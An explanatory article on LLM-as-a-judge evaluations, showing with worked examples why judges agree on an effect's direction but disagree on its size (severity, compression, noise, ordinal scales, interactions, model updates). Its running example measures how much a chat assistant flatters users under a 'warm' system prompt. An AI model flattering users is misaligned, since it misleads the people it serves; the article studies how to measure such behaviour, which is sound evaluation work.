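# Why automated judges agree on the direction of an effect in AI evaluations but not on its size

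## How automated judges turn outputs into measured effects

Large language models now grade much of what other language models write. Researchers call a model in this role an "LLM-as-a-judge", or a judge for short. They turned to judges because many qualities people want from a chat model cannot be checked against an answer key. A short program cannot test whether a summary is clear or whether a reply flatters the person who asked. People can assess these qualities, but a judge can grade thousands of replies more quickly and cheaply. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union describe automated grading, often by a language model, as "increasingly central" to how organisations compare AI models.

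Most of this grading is done to compare, for example, two models, or one model with and without a certain instruction. Two judges that grade the same replies often agree on which side scores higher but disagree, sometimes severalfold, on how much higher. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), two judges scored eight chat models for encouraging users to become emotionally attached to them. The judges put the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order), but the highest score was 7.1 times the lowest under one judge and 2.4 times under the other.

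### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company writes a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, to make its chat assistant warm. Some of the staff worry that a warm assistant will flatter people, so they decide to measure flattery in its responses.

The staff first choose prompts, the messages the assistant will reply to, and sort them into requests for feedback on writing, questions about personal decisions, and plain factual questions. Sorting lets them report results by type and keeps any one type from dominating the set. The assistant then answers every prompt under two conditions, once with the warm instruction and once without it as the control. Everything else stays the same, so the staff can attribute any difference in the replies to the instruction.

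The judge then receives the user's message, one of the assistant's replies and a rubric, which is a written list of scoring levels with the criteria a reply must meet for each. Here the rubric might run from 0, for a reply with no unearned praise, to 10, for one that praises throughout and withholds all criticism. The judge returns a score, usually with a few lines of explanation, and a script collects the scores. The staff average them within each condition and compare the two averages. If the warm replies average 3 and the control replies average 1, they report that the instruction raised flattery by two points.

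That result depends on three choices that have nothing to do with the assistant. The first is the rater, since a different judge model or a person might have given the same replies different numbers. The second is how the staff labelled the prompts, which determines which replies they group together and compare. The third is the scale, which could have run from 1 to 5 or offered only "flattering" and "not flattering".

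There are no settled standards for these choices. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, observe that researchers typically pick the judge's prompt, scale and model by intuition. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe the resulting inconsistency in studies that use SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written summaries. Human annotators rated the summaries for fluency, among other things, on a scale from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries at a time. Later papers that tested judges on SummEval had them rate fluency from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, or pick the more fluent of two summaries. The judges' instructions also defined fluency differently, and one paper gave no definition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same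 graders, rubrics and scoring criteria for everything they compare, which protects comparisons within a study but does little to help readers compare studies from different teams.

### Three forms of judgement

In the flattery evaluation, the judge scores one answer at a time, which the literature calls pointwise or single-answer grading. This is the usual method in healthcare, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found it in 42 of 49 studies. The measured effect is the difference between two average scores, in points on the rubric's scale.

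A judge can also return a yes/no verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gave judges nine models' answers to trivia questions and told them to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". A model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge accepted, so effects are measured in percentage points. Each judge has to decide where to draw the line between the two verdicts, so a strict judge and a lenient one can report quite different percentages for the same answers.

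In the third form, pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one or declares a tie. The result is a win rate, where 50% means no difference. A win rate measures how often one condition beats the other, but not by how much. If the warm replies were only slightly more flattering on every prompt, and the judge noticed each time, they would win 100% of the comparisons. Pairwise judging also requires many more judgments as the number of models grows. Scoring ten models separately takes ten judgments per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 45.

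In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can sway the choice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, made the same choice in both orders in 65% of cases. To correct for this, they had the judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

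Any of the three forms can include a reference answer for the judge to check against. This helps most when the judge might not work out the right answer on its own. On a set of maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

### Direction and size

An effect here is the difference between two conditions in what the ratings are meant to measure, which in the running example is flattery. The direction of an effect is its sign, which shows which condition has more flattery. Its size is how much more, and this can be calculated in several ways.

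The table below uses invented scores. Two judges rated the same ten replies, five from each condition, for flattery on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Control replies | Warm replies | Averages | Raw difference | Ratio | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge B | 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 4 and 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

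The raw difference is one average minus the other: 3 − 1 = 2 for Judge A and 8 − 4 = 4 for Judge B. The ratio is one average divided by the other, so 3 / 1 = 3 and 8 / 4 = 2. The standardized difference takes one more step. It divides the raw difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores scatter around their average:

d = (average of warm replies − average of control replies) / pooled standard deviation

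"Pooled" means combined across the two conditions; with equal numbers of replies in each, it is the square root of the mean of the two variances. Judge A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions and Judge B's have one of 2, which gives 2 / 1 = 2 and 4 / 2 = 2. This version of the measure is called Cohen's d, after the statistician who also proposed the usual rule of thumb: 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (Cohen warned against applying those labels across fields without thought, as the *Veterinarians’ brief guide to confidence intervals, standardized effect size* points out.)

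Both judges find that the warm prompt raises flattery, but which judge shows the larger effect depends on the measure. Judge B's effect is twice Judge A's by raw difference, Judge A's is larger by ratio, and the two are equal by standardized difference. The judges rank the ten replies in exactly the same order, and Judge B's score is always two more than double Judge A's. They therefore differ only in their response function, the rule by which a rater turns the quality it perceives into a score.

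Standardized differences are particularly useful when studies assess the same outcome on different scales, according to *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values*, a guide to reporting biomedical research. But because they are divided by the scatter of the scores, they also depend on it. If two of Judge B's control scores changed, the first from 2 to 0 and the last from 6 to 8, the averages, the raw difference and the ratio would all stay the same, but the standardized difference would fall from 2 to about 1.5. A judge that scores erratically will therefore tend to produce smaller standardized effects than a steady one, even if the two agree on average. Ratios depend on where the scale puts its zero. If the rubric had run from 1 to 11, with every score one point higher, Judge A's ratio would have dropped from 3 to 2 with no change in the replies.

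How far these scores can be trusted depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel ratings agree, and random error lowers it. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, and systematic error undermines it. Chehbouni and colleagues take this division of errors from measurement theory in the social sciences and argue that research on judges has concentrated on reliability and neglected validity. A judge could return the same ten scores on every run and still be rating friendliness when the staff wanted it to rate flattery. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity as well as reproducibility.

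A company that wants the less flattering of two prompts needs to know only which scores lower, but many decisions depend on the size of the difference. Suppose the company will ship the warm prompt only if it adds no more than three points of flattery. It would then ship the prompt if it used Judge A but not if it used Judge B. Size also matters when comparing results across laboratories. If one laboratory reports two added points using Judge A, and another, testing a different assistant, reports four using Judge B, nobody can tell from those figures whether the second assistant is any worse. Users may also like the warm prompt, and whether that justifies the extra flattery depends on how much it adds.

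### Where the practice came from, and how often anyone checks it

The use of strong language models as graders took its present form in 2023, when several groups were trying it and Zheng and colleagues studied it systematically. They wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on which of two models had answered better. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and voted for the better reply. GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

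That figure did much to establish the method, but it is evidence about direction because it measures which answer won. The same paper says that scores for single answers would probably shift more than pairwise results if the judge changed. A year later, Thakur and colleagues reported a similar problem with size when judges gave yes/no verdicts. Judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of individual answers could still give a model an overall score more than ten points away from the human one. Mistral 7B, a small judge that agreed with people on individual answers much less than the best judges did, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did.

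Use of judges has since grown quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on natural language generation (systems that produce text, such as summarizers and chatbots) from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 used a judge. In 2025, 46% did, and judges overtook human evaluation, which had fallen from 51% to 43%.

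Most studies that use an automated judge don't check it against human ratings, but the share that do is nearly five times the "fewer than 8%" that Vaugrante and Hagendorff report. That figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who found 254 papers that compared a judge's results with human ratings. Those papers are 7.6% of all 3,334 papers in the sample, but 37.4% of the 679 that used a judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff give the first percentage as a share of the studies that use a judge. In 2025 alone, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so roughly a third of the papers that used a judge validated it.

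A second count found that checking the judge was somewhat more common. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers for key phrases and found 19 that used a judge in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Of the papers with a judge, 61.4% also reported some human evaluation, and 86.2% of those mentioned validating or manually checking the judge's output, or about 53% of all papers with a judge. This count is higher partly because it includes papers that only mention checking, while Yang and colleagues counted those that reported a comparison of results. The methods also differ. Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers. Schmidtová and colleagues tried that, found that the models missed too much, and instead used keyword patterns that they describe as conservative. In both counts, somewhat more than a third of the papers with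 a judge contain no human evaluation.

In healthcare, where a wrong score could do more damage, Li and colleagues found that 13 of the 49 studies had no human validators and the other 36 had a median of three. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now tells evaluators to validate judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

Even researchers who do make the comparison mostly report it as a correlation, most commonly Spearman's or Pearson's, according to Yang and colleagues. Spearman's coefficient measures whether two raters put items in the same order, and Pearson's measures whether their scores rise and fall together along a straight line. If a panel of people replaced Judge B in the table above, both coefficients would be a perfect 1, even though the panel's raw difference would be twice the judge's.

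## Why direction can survive when size does not

Judge B's scores in the table above followed a simple rule: double Judge A's score and add two. That rule is a straight line, which is also the simplest model of how a judge turns what it perceives into a number:

score = a + b × Q + noise

Q is the true amount of the quality, here flattery. The offset a is a constant that the judge adds to every score. The slope b is how many points the score rises when Q rises by one. The noise is random error that averages to zero over many replies. If Judge A's scores equal the true amounts of flattery, then Judge A has an offset of 0 and a slope of 1, and Judge B has an offset of 2 and a slope of 2.

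### Offset and slope

The offset represents severity. A severe judge has a lower offset than the reference, and a lenient judge has a higher one. Severity refers only to the numbers, so on a flattery scale a severe judge gives low flattery scores. The slope represents compression. A judge with a slope of 0.5 reduces a real difference of four points to two.

Averaging the scores in each condition removes the noise and leaves

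average for warm replies = a + b × (average Q of warm replies)

average for control replies = a + b × (average Q of control replies)

When the staff subtract the second line from the first, the offset drops out, and the raw difference is b times the true difference. Any two judges with positive slopes therefore agree on which condition has more flattery, however severe or lenient they are. The size of the difference each judge reports is proportional to its slope, so a judge with a slope of 1.2 reports four times the effect that a judge with a slope of 0.3 reports. The direction reverses only if a judge's slope is negative, meaning that it gives lower scores to more flattering replies.

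The offset changes the ratio between two averages because it raises or lowers both by the same amount, which changes the smaller one proportionally more. A difference in severity alone could produce a disagreement as wide as the one in *CoMPASS*, where the two judges' ratios were 7.1 and 2.4. If the first judge's lowest average were 1 and its highest 7.1, adding about 3.4 to every score would lower the ratio to 2.4 without changing the differences between models.

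*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gave the classic account of why this happens. It sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without spoiling their use. On an interval scale such as Celsius, one can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. The zero is a convention, so ratios are meaningless. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F. Ratios make sense only on a ratio scale, such as length or weight, which has a true zero. A flattery rubric that defines 0 as "no unearned praise" appears to have a true zero, but the judge's scores don't have one if in practice it never scores below 2.

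### Yes/no verdicts

The same model covers judges that return a verdict instead of a score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge with two numbers. Its sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it says yes when the right answer is yes. Its specificity, q0, is the probability that it says no when the right answer is no. If a share θ of the replies really are flattering, the judge will flag q1 × θ of all replies correctly and (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) by mistake. Adding the two gives

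observed rate = (1 − q0) + (q1 + q0 − 1) × θ

This is again a straight line, with an offset of 1 − q0 and a slope of q1 + q0 − 1. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions, the offset cancels in the difference, and the observed difference is q1 + q0 − 1 times the true difference.

Suppose that 40% of the warm replies and 20% of the control replies are truly flattering.

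| | Warm replies | Control replies | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Judge with q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.95 | 41% | 23% | 18 points | 1.8 |
| Judge with q1 = 0.7, q0 = 0.8 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

The less accurate judge gets the rate for the warm replies exactly right and still reports half the true effect. Its two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 40%. Below 40%, it wrongly flags more plain replies than it misses flattering ones, so it overstates the rate. Above 40%, it understates the rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the rate at which the errors cancel, (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). In their example, a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above. That judge's slope is 0.6, so a real ten-point improvement between two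 models would show up as six points.

Two judges can also report very different rates but the same gap between conditions. A strict judge with q1 = 0.7 and q0 = 0.95 would find flattery in 31% of the warm replies and 18% of the control replies. A lenient judge with those two values swapped would find it in 56% and 43%. Both have a slope of 0.65, so both report a gap of 13 points.

The slope for a yes-or-no judge can never exceed 1, unlike the slope for a scoring judge, so equal error rates can shrink a gap in percentage points but cannot enlarge it. In the extreme case that Lee and colleagues describe, the judge says yes to everything, the slope is zero and the effect vanishes. If q1 and q0 add up to less than 1, the slope is negative and the direction reverses, but such a judge would do better with its yes and no answers swapped. Errors that shrink the difference between two rates can still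 leave their ratio unchanged. For example, a judge that misses half of the flattering replies and never flags a plain one would report true rates of 40% and 20% as 20% and 10%, which halves the difference but preserves the ratio.

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in every condition. A judge that makes more mistakes on warm replies than on control replies has a different line for each, so the offsets no longer cancel. When the rates are equal and people have checked enough verdicts to estimate them, the staff can solve the formula for θ, the true rate.

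### Noise

Random error leaves the raw difference alone, apart from chance variation that shrinks as the number of replies grows. It does reduce the standardized difference, by an amount that depends on the judge's reliability. Within each condition, the variance of the scores is the part that comes from real variation in flattery, b² × var(Q), plus the variance of the noise. The reliability of the scores is the first part's share of the total:

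reliability = b² × var(Q) / (b² × var(Q) + var(noise))

Dividing the raw difference by the square root of the total variance then gives

observed d = true d × √reliability

Suppose true flattery has a standard deviation of 1 within each condition and the warm prompt raises it by half a point, so the true d is 0.5. A judge with a slope of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 has a reliability of 0.64. The staff will find a d of about 0.4, which is the true d multiplied by 0.8, the square root of the reliability. If they average four runs of the same judge on each of the same replies, and the errors are independent from run to run, the standard deviation of the noise halves and d rises to 0.47.

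Compression without noise doesn't change d, because it shrinks the difference and the standard deviation by the same factor. Scores from a noiseless judge with a slope of 0.5 would have a raw difference of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the correct d of 0.5. But real judges are noisy, and a given amount of noise lowers d more when scores are compressed. With a slope of 0.5 and the same noise as before, d falls to 0.28.

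| Feature of the judge | Raw difference | Ratio of averages | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (severity) | No change | Changes | No change |
| Slope (compression) | Multiplied by the slope | No change if the offset is zero | No change if there is no noise |
| Noise | No change on average | Little change with many replies | Multiplied by √reliability |

Each of the three ways of expressing size is therefore immune to some distortions but not others. All three have the same sign as the true effect, as long as the slope is positive and the averages stay above zero.

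### When the response function bends

A straight line assumes that a step from 1 to 2 means as much as a step from 8 to 9, which may not be true of judges' scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, note that language models are known to avoid extreme categories, which suggests that their scores respond less to differences near the ends of the scale. If we can assume only that more flattery gets a higher score, the scores form what Stevens called an ordinal scale. Only the order of the numbers carries information, as with the hardness of minerals, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original.

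Strictly speaking, this rules out averages. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with useful results, and he saw no good purpose in banning the practice. He wrote that an average is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Later statisticians objected to his whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that software designers were reviving it without answering the criticisms it had faced from the start. But we can ask how unequal steps would affect a particular comparison without accepting Stevens's rules about permitted statistics.

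The answer comes from calculating the average another way. We start at the lowest score and, for each step up the scale, add the size of the step times the share of replies that reach it. The table below does this for the ten replies as Judge A scored them.

| Share of replies scoring at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control replies (0, 0, 1, 2, 2) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
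| Warm replies (2, 2, 3, 4, 4) | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 3 |
| Gap | 40 points | 60 points | 60 points | 40 points | 2 |

With steps of one point each, the gaps add up to 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2, the raw difference. Suppose another judge ranks the replies identically but takes half-point steps at the bottom of the scale and two-point steps at the top. Its raw difference is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.5. The size of the effect is a sum of the gaps weighted by the judge's step sizes, so it can differ between judges. The sign stays positive because every gap and every weight is positive.

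Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. One condition dominates another if, at every level of the scale, the share of its replies that reach that level is at least as large as the other's, and at some level it is larger. If this holds for true quality, every response function that rises throughout will put the dominant condition ahead. A function that rises but has flat stretches can hide the effect if all the differences fall where it is flat, but it cannot reverse the effect.

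When the distributions cross, two judges can put any set of replies in the same order and still disagree about which assistant flatters more. Suppose one judge gives every reply from a steady assistant a flattery score of 3, and gives half of an erratic assistant's replies a 1 and the other half a 4.5. The steady assistant has the higher average, 3 against 2.75. A second judge gives scores proportional to the squares of the first judge's scores, so strong flattery counts for much more. The squares average 9 for the steady assistant and (1 + 20.25) / 2, or about 10.6, for the erratic one, so the second judge rates the erratic assistant as more flattering.

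Yes/no verdicts have the same problem because they depend on the cutoff. A judge that labels replies "flattering" at a score of 2 or higher would flag all of the steady assistant's replies and half of the erratic one's. With a cutoff of 4, it would still flag half of the erratic assistant's replies but none of the steady one's.

Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires in which people rate their agreement or satisfaction in a few ordered categories. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reviewed articles in three leading psychology journals, and every one that analysed such ratings treated them as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce effects where none exist, hide real ones and put two averages in the wrong order. Averaging several such ratings did not solve the problem. The lecture notes *Ordinal Models* also include distorted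 estimates of an effect's size among these errors.

### The dispute over happiness scales

The longest argument over whether such reversals matter in practice is about happiness surveys. In these surveys, people describe themselves as "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and economists compare the average answers across countries or years. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argued that such data can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

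Bond and Lang start from the fact that each answer covers a range of feelings. To estimate the feelings themselves, researchers often use an ordered probit model, which assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in the population and that people switch from one answer to the next at fixed cutoffs. Liddell and Kruschke recommend this type of model for ordinal data. Bond and Lang pointed out that two bell curves with different spreads always cross, so neither group dominates the other. Some stretching of the happiness scale will therefore always reverse the groups' ranking.

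In one of their invented examples, 20% of people in group A are very happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are not too happy. In group B the figures are 28%, 53% and 19%. Group B looks happier at both cutoffs, and its fitted bell curve has a higher average, 0.60 against 0.50. But group B's curve is also wider, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59, and the curves cross at the 13th percentile. Below that point, group B's people are worse off than group A's under the model. If differences among the unhappiest people are given enough weight, group A ranks as the happier group.

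In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied the argument to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None could be established without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. They also tested the assumption that different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way, and rejected it in every case where the data allowed a test.

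Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that most findings are safer than this suggests. They proved that relabelling the answers can reverse an effect only if the effect runs in different directions at different levels of the scale. If the gaps in a table like the one above all have the same sign, no relabelling that keeps the order can reverse the average. Group B meets this condition because it has the larger share of people both at "pretty happy" or above and at "very happy". The reversal there depends entirely on what a bell curve implies about feelings inside the "not too happy" category, where the survey has no data. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative.

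The two sides also analysed the same real case, the Easterlin paradox, which holds that rising national income does not make a country happier in the long run. In US data from 1973 to 2006, the shares of people who were "not too happy" and "very happy" both fell as income grew. The first change raises average happiness and the second lowers it, so the sign of the overall effect does depend on the labels. With equal steps between the three answers, average happiness fell slightly. Kaiser and Vendrik calculated that it would rise instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". They think a ratio of that size may be plausible, but no relabelling made the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang got a significant rise with their bell-curve method, but Kaiser and Vendrik calculated that this required each step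 to be about nine times the next.

Kaiser and Vendrik add that people seem to use response scales roughly linearly, though less so when there are only three options. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every variable they examined.

For automated judges, the reply to Bond and Lang is more useful than the original objection. The staff in the running example can calculate the gap at every score level in a few minutes. If all the gaps favour the warm replies, no rescaling of that judge's scores will change the direction of the effect. A fine scale also hides less variation within each score than a three-way question does. Because one judge scores both conditions, whereas survey respondents each rate only themselves, it is more reasonable to assume a common response function, though this is still an assumption. The evidence that scale use is roughly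 linear does not carry over, because it comes from people and a language model may space its scores differently.

### Comparing one effect with another

Evaluators often want to compare effects, for example to find out whether the warm prompt raises flattery more for feedback on writing than for factual questions. Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. Its direction is much less protected from distortions in a judge's scoring than the direction of a simple difference.

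Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, consider a trip of 100 kilometres. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. Speed and travel time rank trips of this length in the same order, fastest to slowest, but the two changes are equal only when measured as speed.

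Judges can differ in the same way. In the invented scores below, all replies within a cell are equally flattering, and the control replies to requests for feedback are exactly as flattering as the warm replies to factual questions.

| | Factual questions, control to warm | Feedback on writing, control to warm | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 1 to 4 (+3) | 4 to 9 (+5) | Feedback |
| Judge D | 3 to 6 (+3) | 6 to 9 (+3) | Neither |
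| Judge E | 1 to 6 (+5) | 6 to 8 (+2) | Factual |

All three judges rank the replies identically, and all three find that the warm prompt raises flattery for both types of prompt. But each gives a different answer about which type has the larger increase. A company relying on Judge C would work on the assistant's feedback first, while one relying on Judge E would start with its factual answers.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) makes this point about memory research. Loftus imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops more in the second. A researcher would usually conclude that the first condition gives better memory, that memory fades with time, and that it fades faster in the second condition. Loftus drew four curves that might link the quality of a memory to the chance of recalling it. The first two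 conclusions held under all four curves, but the third held under two, disappeared under another and reversed under the last.

The only interactions that every increasing curve preserves are crossovers, where the direction of one effect depends on the other factor. If the warm prompt raised flattery in feedback but lowered it in factual answers, no judge whose scores rise with flattery could make the two effects equal, at least when the replies within each cell are alike. The direction of a simple difference is also safe when each condition has a single underlying value, as in the examples of Loftus, who regarded simple differences as always safe. When a condition's average covers replies that vary in quality, the direction is safe only if the dominance condition holds.

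Wagenmakers and colleagues show that such problems can arise in the middle of a scale, although researchers often blame them on scores that pile up at the top or bottom. In a standard model of quick decisions, an improvement in reaction time from 350 to 300 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in the underlying process than one from 650 to 600. They also surveyed students and faculty, textbooks and a year of articles in *Psychology and Aging*, and concluded that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus wrote about it. Liddell and Kruschke found the same false alarms, misses and reversals in interactions as in simple comparisons.

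A judge with a straight-line response cannot distort the relative sizes of effects, because it multiplies every effect by the same slope. An effect that is truly twice another stays twice as large. Even then, which effect looks larger can depend on how it is measured. Judge C's scores show a larger raw difference for feedback (+5) than for factual questions (+3), but a larger ratio for factual questions, where flattery quadruples, than for feedback, where it rises by a factor of 2.25.

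When the response function is unknown, Kaiser and Vendrik's method can still put limits on the ratio of two effects. Suppose the company tests an "enthusiastic" prompt alongside the warm one, and Judge A scores its five replies 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4. The gaps from the control are 20, 40, 20 and 20 points for the enthusiastic prompt, compared with 40, 60, 60 and 40 for the warm prompt. Dividing the warm prompt's gaps by the enthusiastic prompt's gives ratios of 2, 1.5, 3 and 2. The warm prompt's effect is twice as large by Judge A's averages, and respacing the scores would keep that ratio between 1.5 and 3. The staff could say with some confidence that the warm prompt adds more flattery, but not precisely how much more.

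When verdicts are yes/no, measuring the difference between two conditions requires the judge to have equal error rates in both. Comparing that difference across prompt types also requires the error rates to be equal across the types. Suppose a model judges factual questions with the error rates of the more accurate judge in the earlier table, and judges feedback, where flattery is harder to tell from deserved praise, with those of the less accurate one. If the warm prompt raised the true rate from 20% to 40% for both types, the staff would see a rise of 18 points for factual questions and 10 for feedback, and could easily conclude that the prompt does more harm to factual answers.

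## How the choice of judge changes the size of an effect

Most of the evidence on how real judges differ comes from essay scoring, because people have graded thousands of essays on fixed scales and researchers can compare a judge's scores with theirs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited twelve judges from four providers in this way. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

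The judges scored each of 2,377 essays three times. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM essays can earn up to 200 points for each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000. The other 1,400 essays were in English, and two trained raters had graded each one.

### Severity

On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to a judge's scores or subtracting one doesn't change a correlation. Claude's correlation was 0.53 and Llama's was 0.50, so someone choosing between the two by correlation would have picked the more severe judge.

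The human ENEM scores came from online correction platforms, with only one set of scores per essay, so the exact zero point for severity is unknown, but the spread between judges does not depend on that zero point. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of the most severe and most lenient of eleven judges differed by 15% to 33%. The gap between the extremes of eleven judges would normally be larger than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' averages still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

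Sunkavalli then divided the variance of the ENEM scores by source:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| A judge's overall severity | 16.7% |
| A judge's extra severity on particular topics | 1.0% |
| A judge's disagreement about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 7.8% |

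A judge's overall severity, or offset, cancels out of a comparison between two conditions when the same judge scores both. Disagreement between judges about particular essays does not cancel within a pair of texts. It averages out over many texts if it is unrelated to the condition, but otherwise it becomes part of the measured effect, as when a judge prefers the style of its own model family.

A judge's severity also matters when a cutoff turns scores into verdicts. With a pass mark of 600 on ENEM, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. When a judge fails nearly everything, pass rates have little room to differ between conditions.

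A judge's severity might also affect whether evaluators choose it. They often rank candidate judges by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human scores that penalizes large disagreements most. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When Sunkavalli corrected each judge's scores for severity, 16 pairs of judges swapped places in this ranking. But the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 that chance could produce across 66 pairs. The test was not sensitive enough to rule out real reversals smaller than about 0.11.

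A judge's severity can also vary. Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89), but changed it considerably in English (0.56). An offset measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

### Model updates

Severity cancels only while the judge stays the same, and providers update their models often. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

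| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The largest was 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. If a team scored its control replies before such an update and its treated replies afterwards, it would report a fairly large effect even if the replies were identical. Sunkavalli accessed the models through one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts. A team using the same service would face the same problem.

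Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity without changing agreement with human scores, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, though the smallest needed about 100 essays. This check requires access to the old version, and the provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

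### Compression, ceilings and avoided extremes

A difference in slope changes the raw effect even when one judge scores everything, but slopes are harder to measure than offsets. On ENEM, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Random error in the human scores would produce some of this apparently strong compression, through regression to the mean. The essays with the highest human scores include some that the rater overrated, and any second rater would tend to score those lower.

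The English essays allowed a fairer test. Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's score and measured the judges against the second rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting. All eleven judges compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge stretched the scale. The same judges could therefore understate an effect on one kind of writing and overstate it on another.

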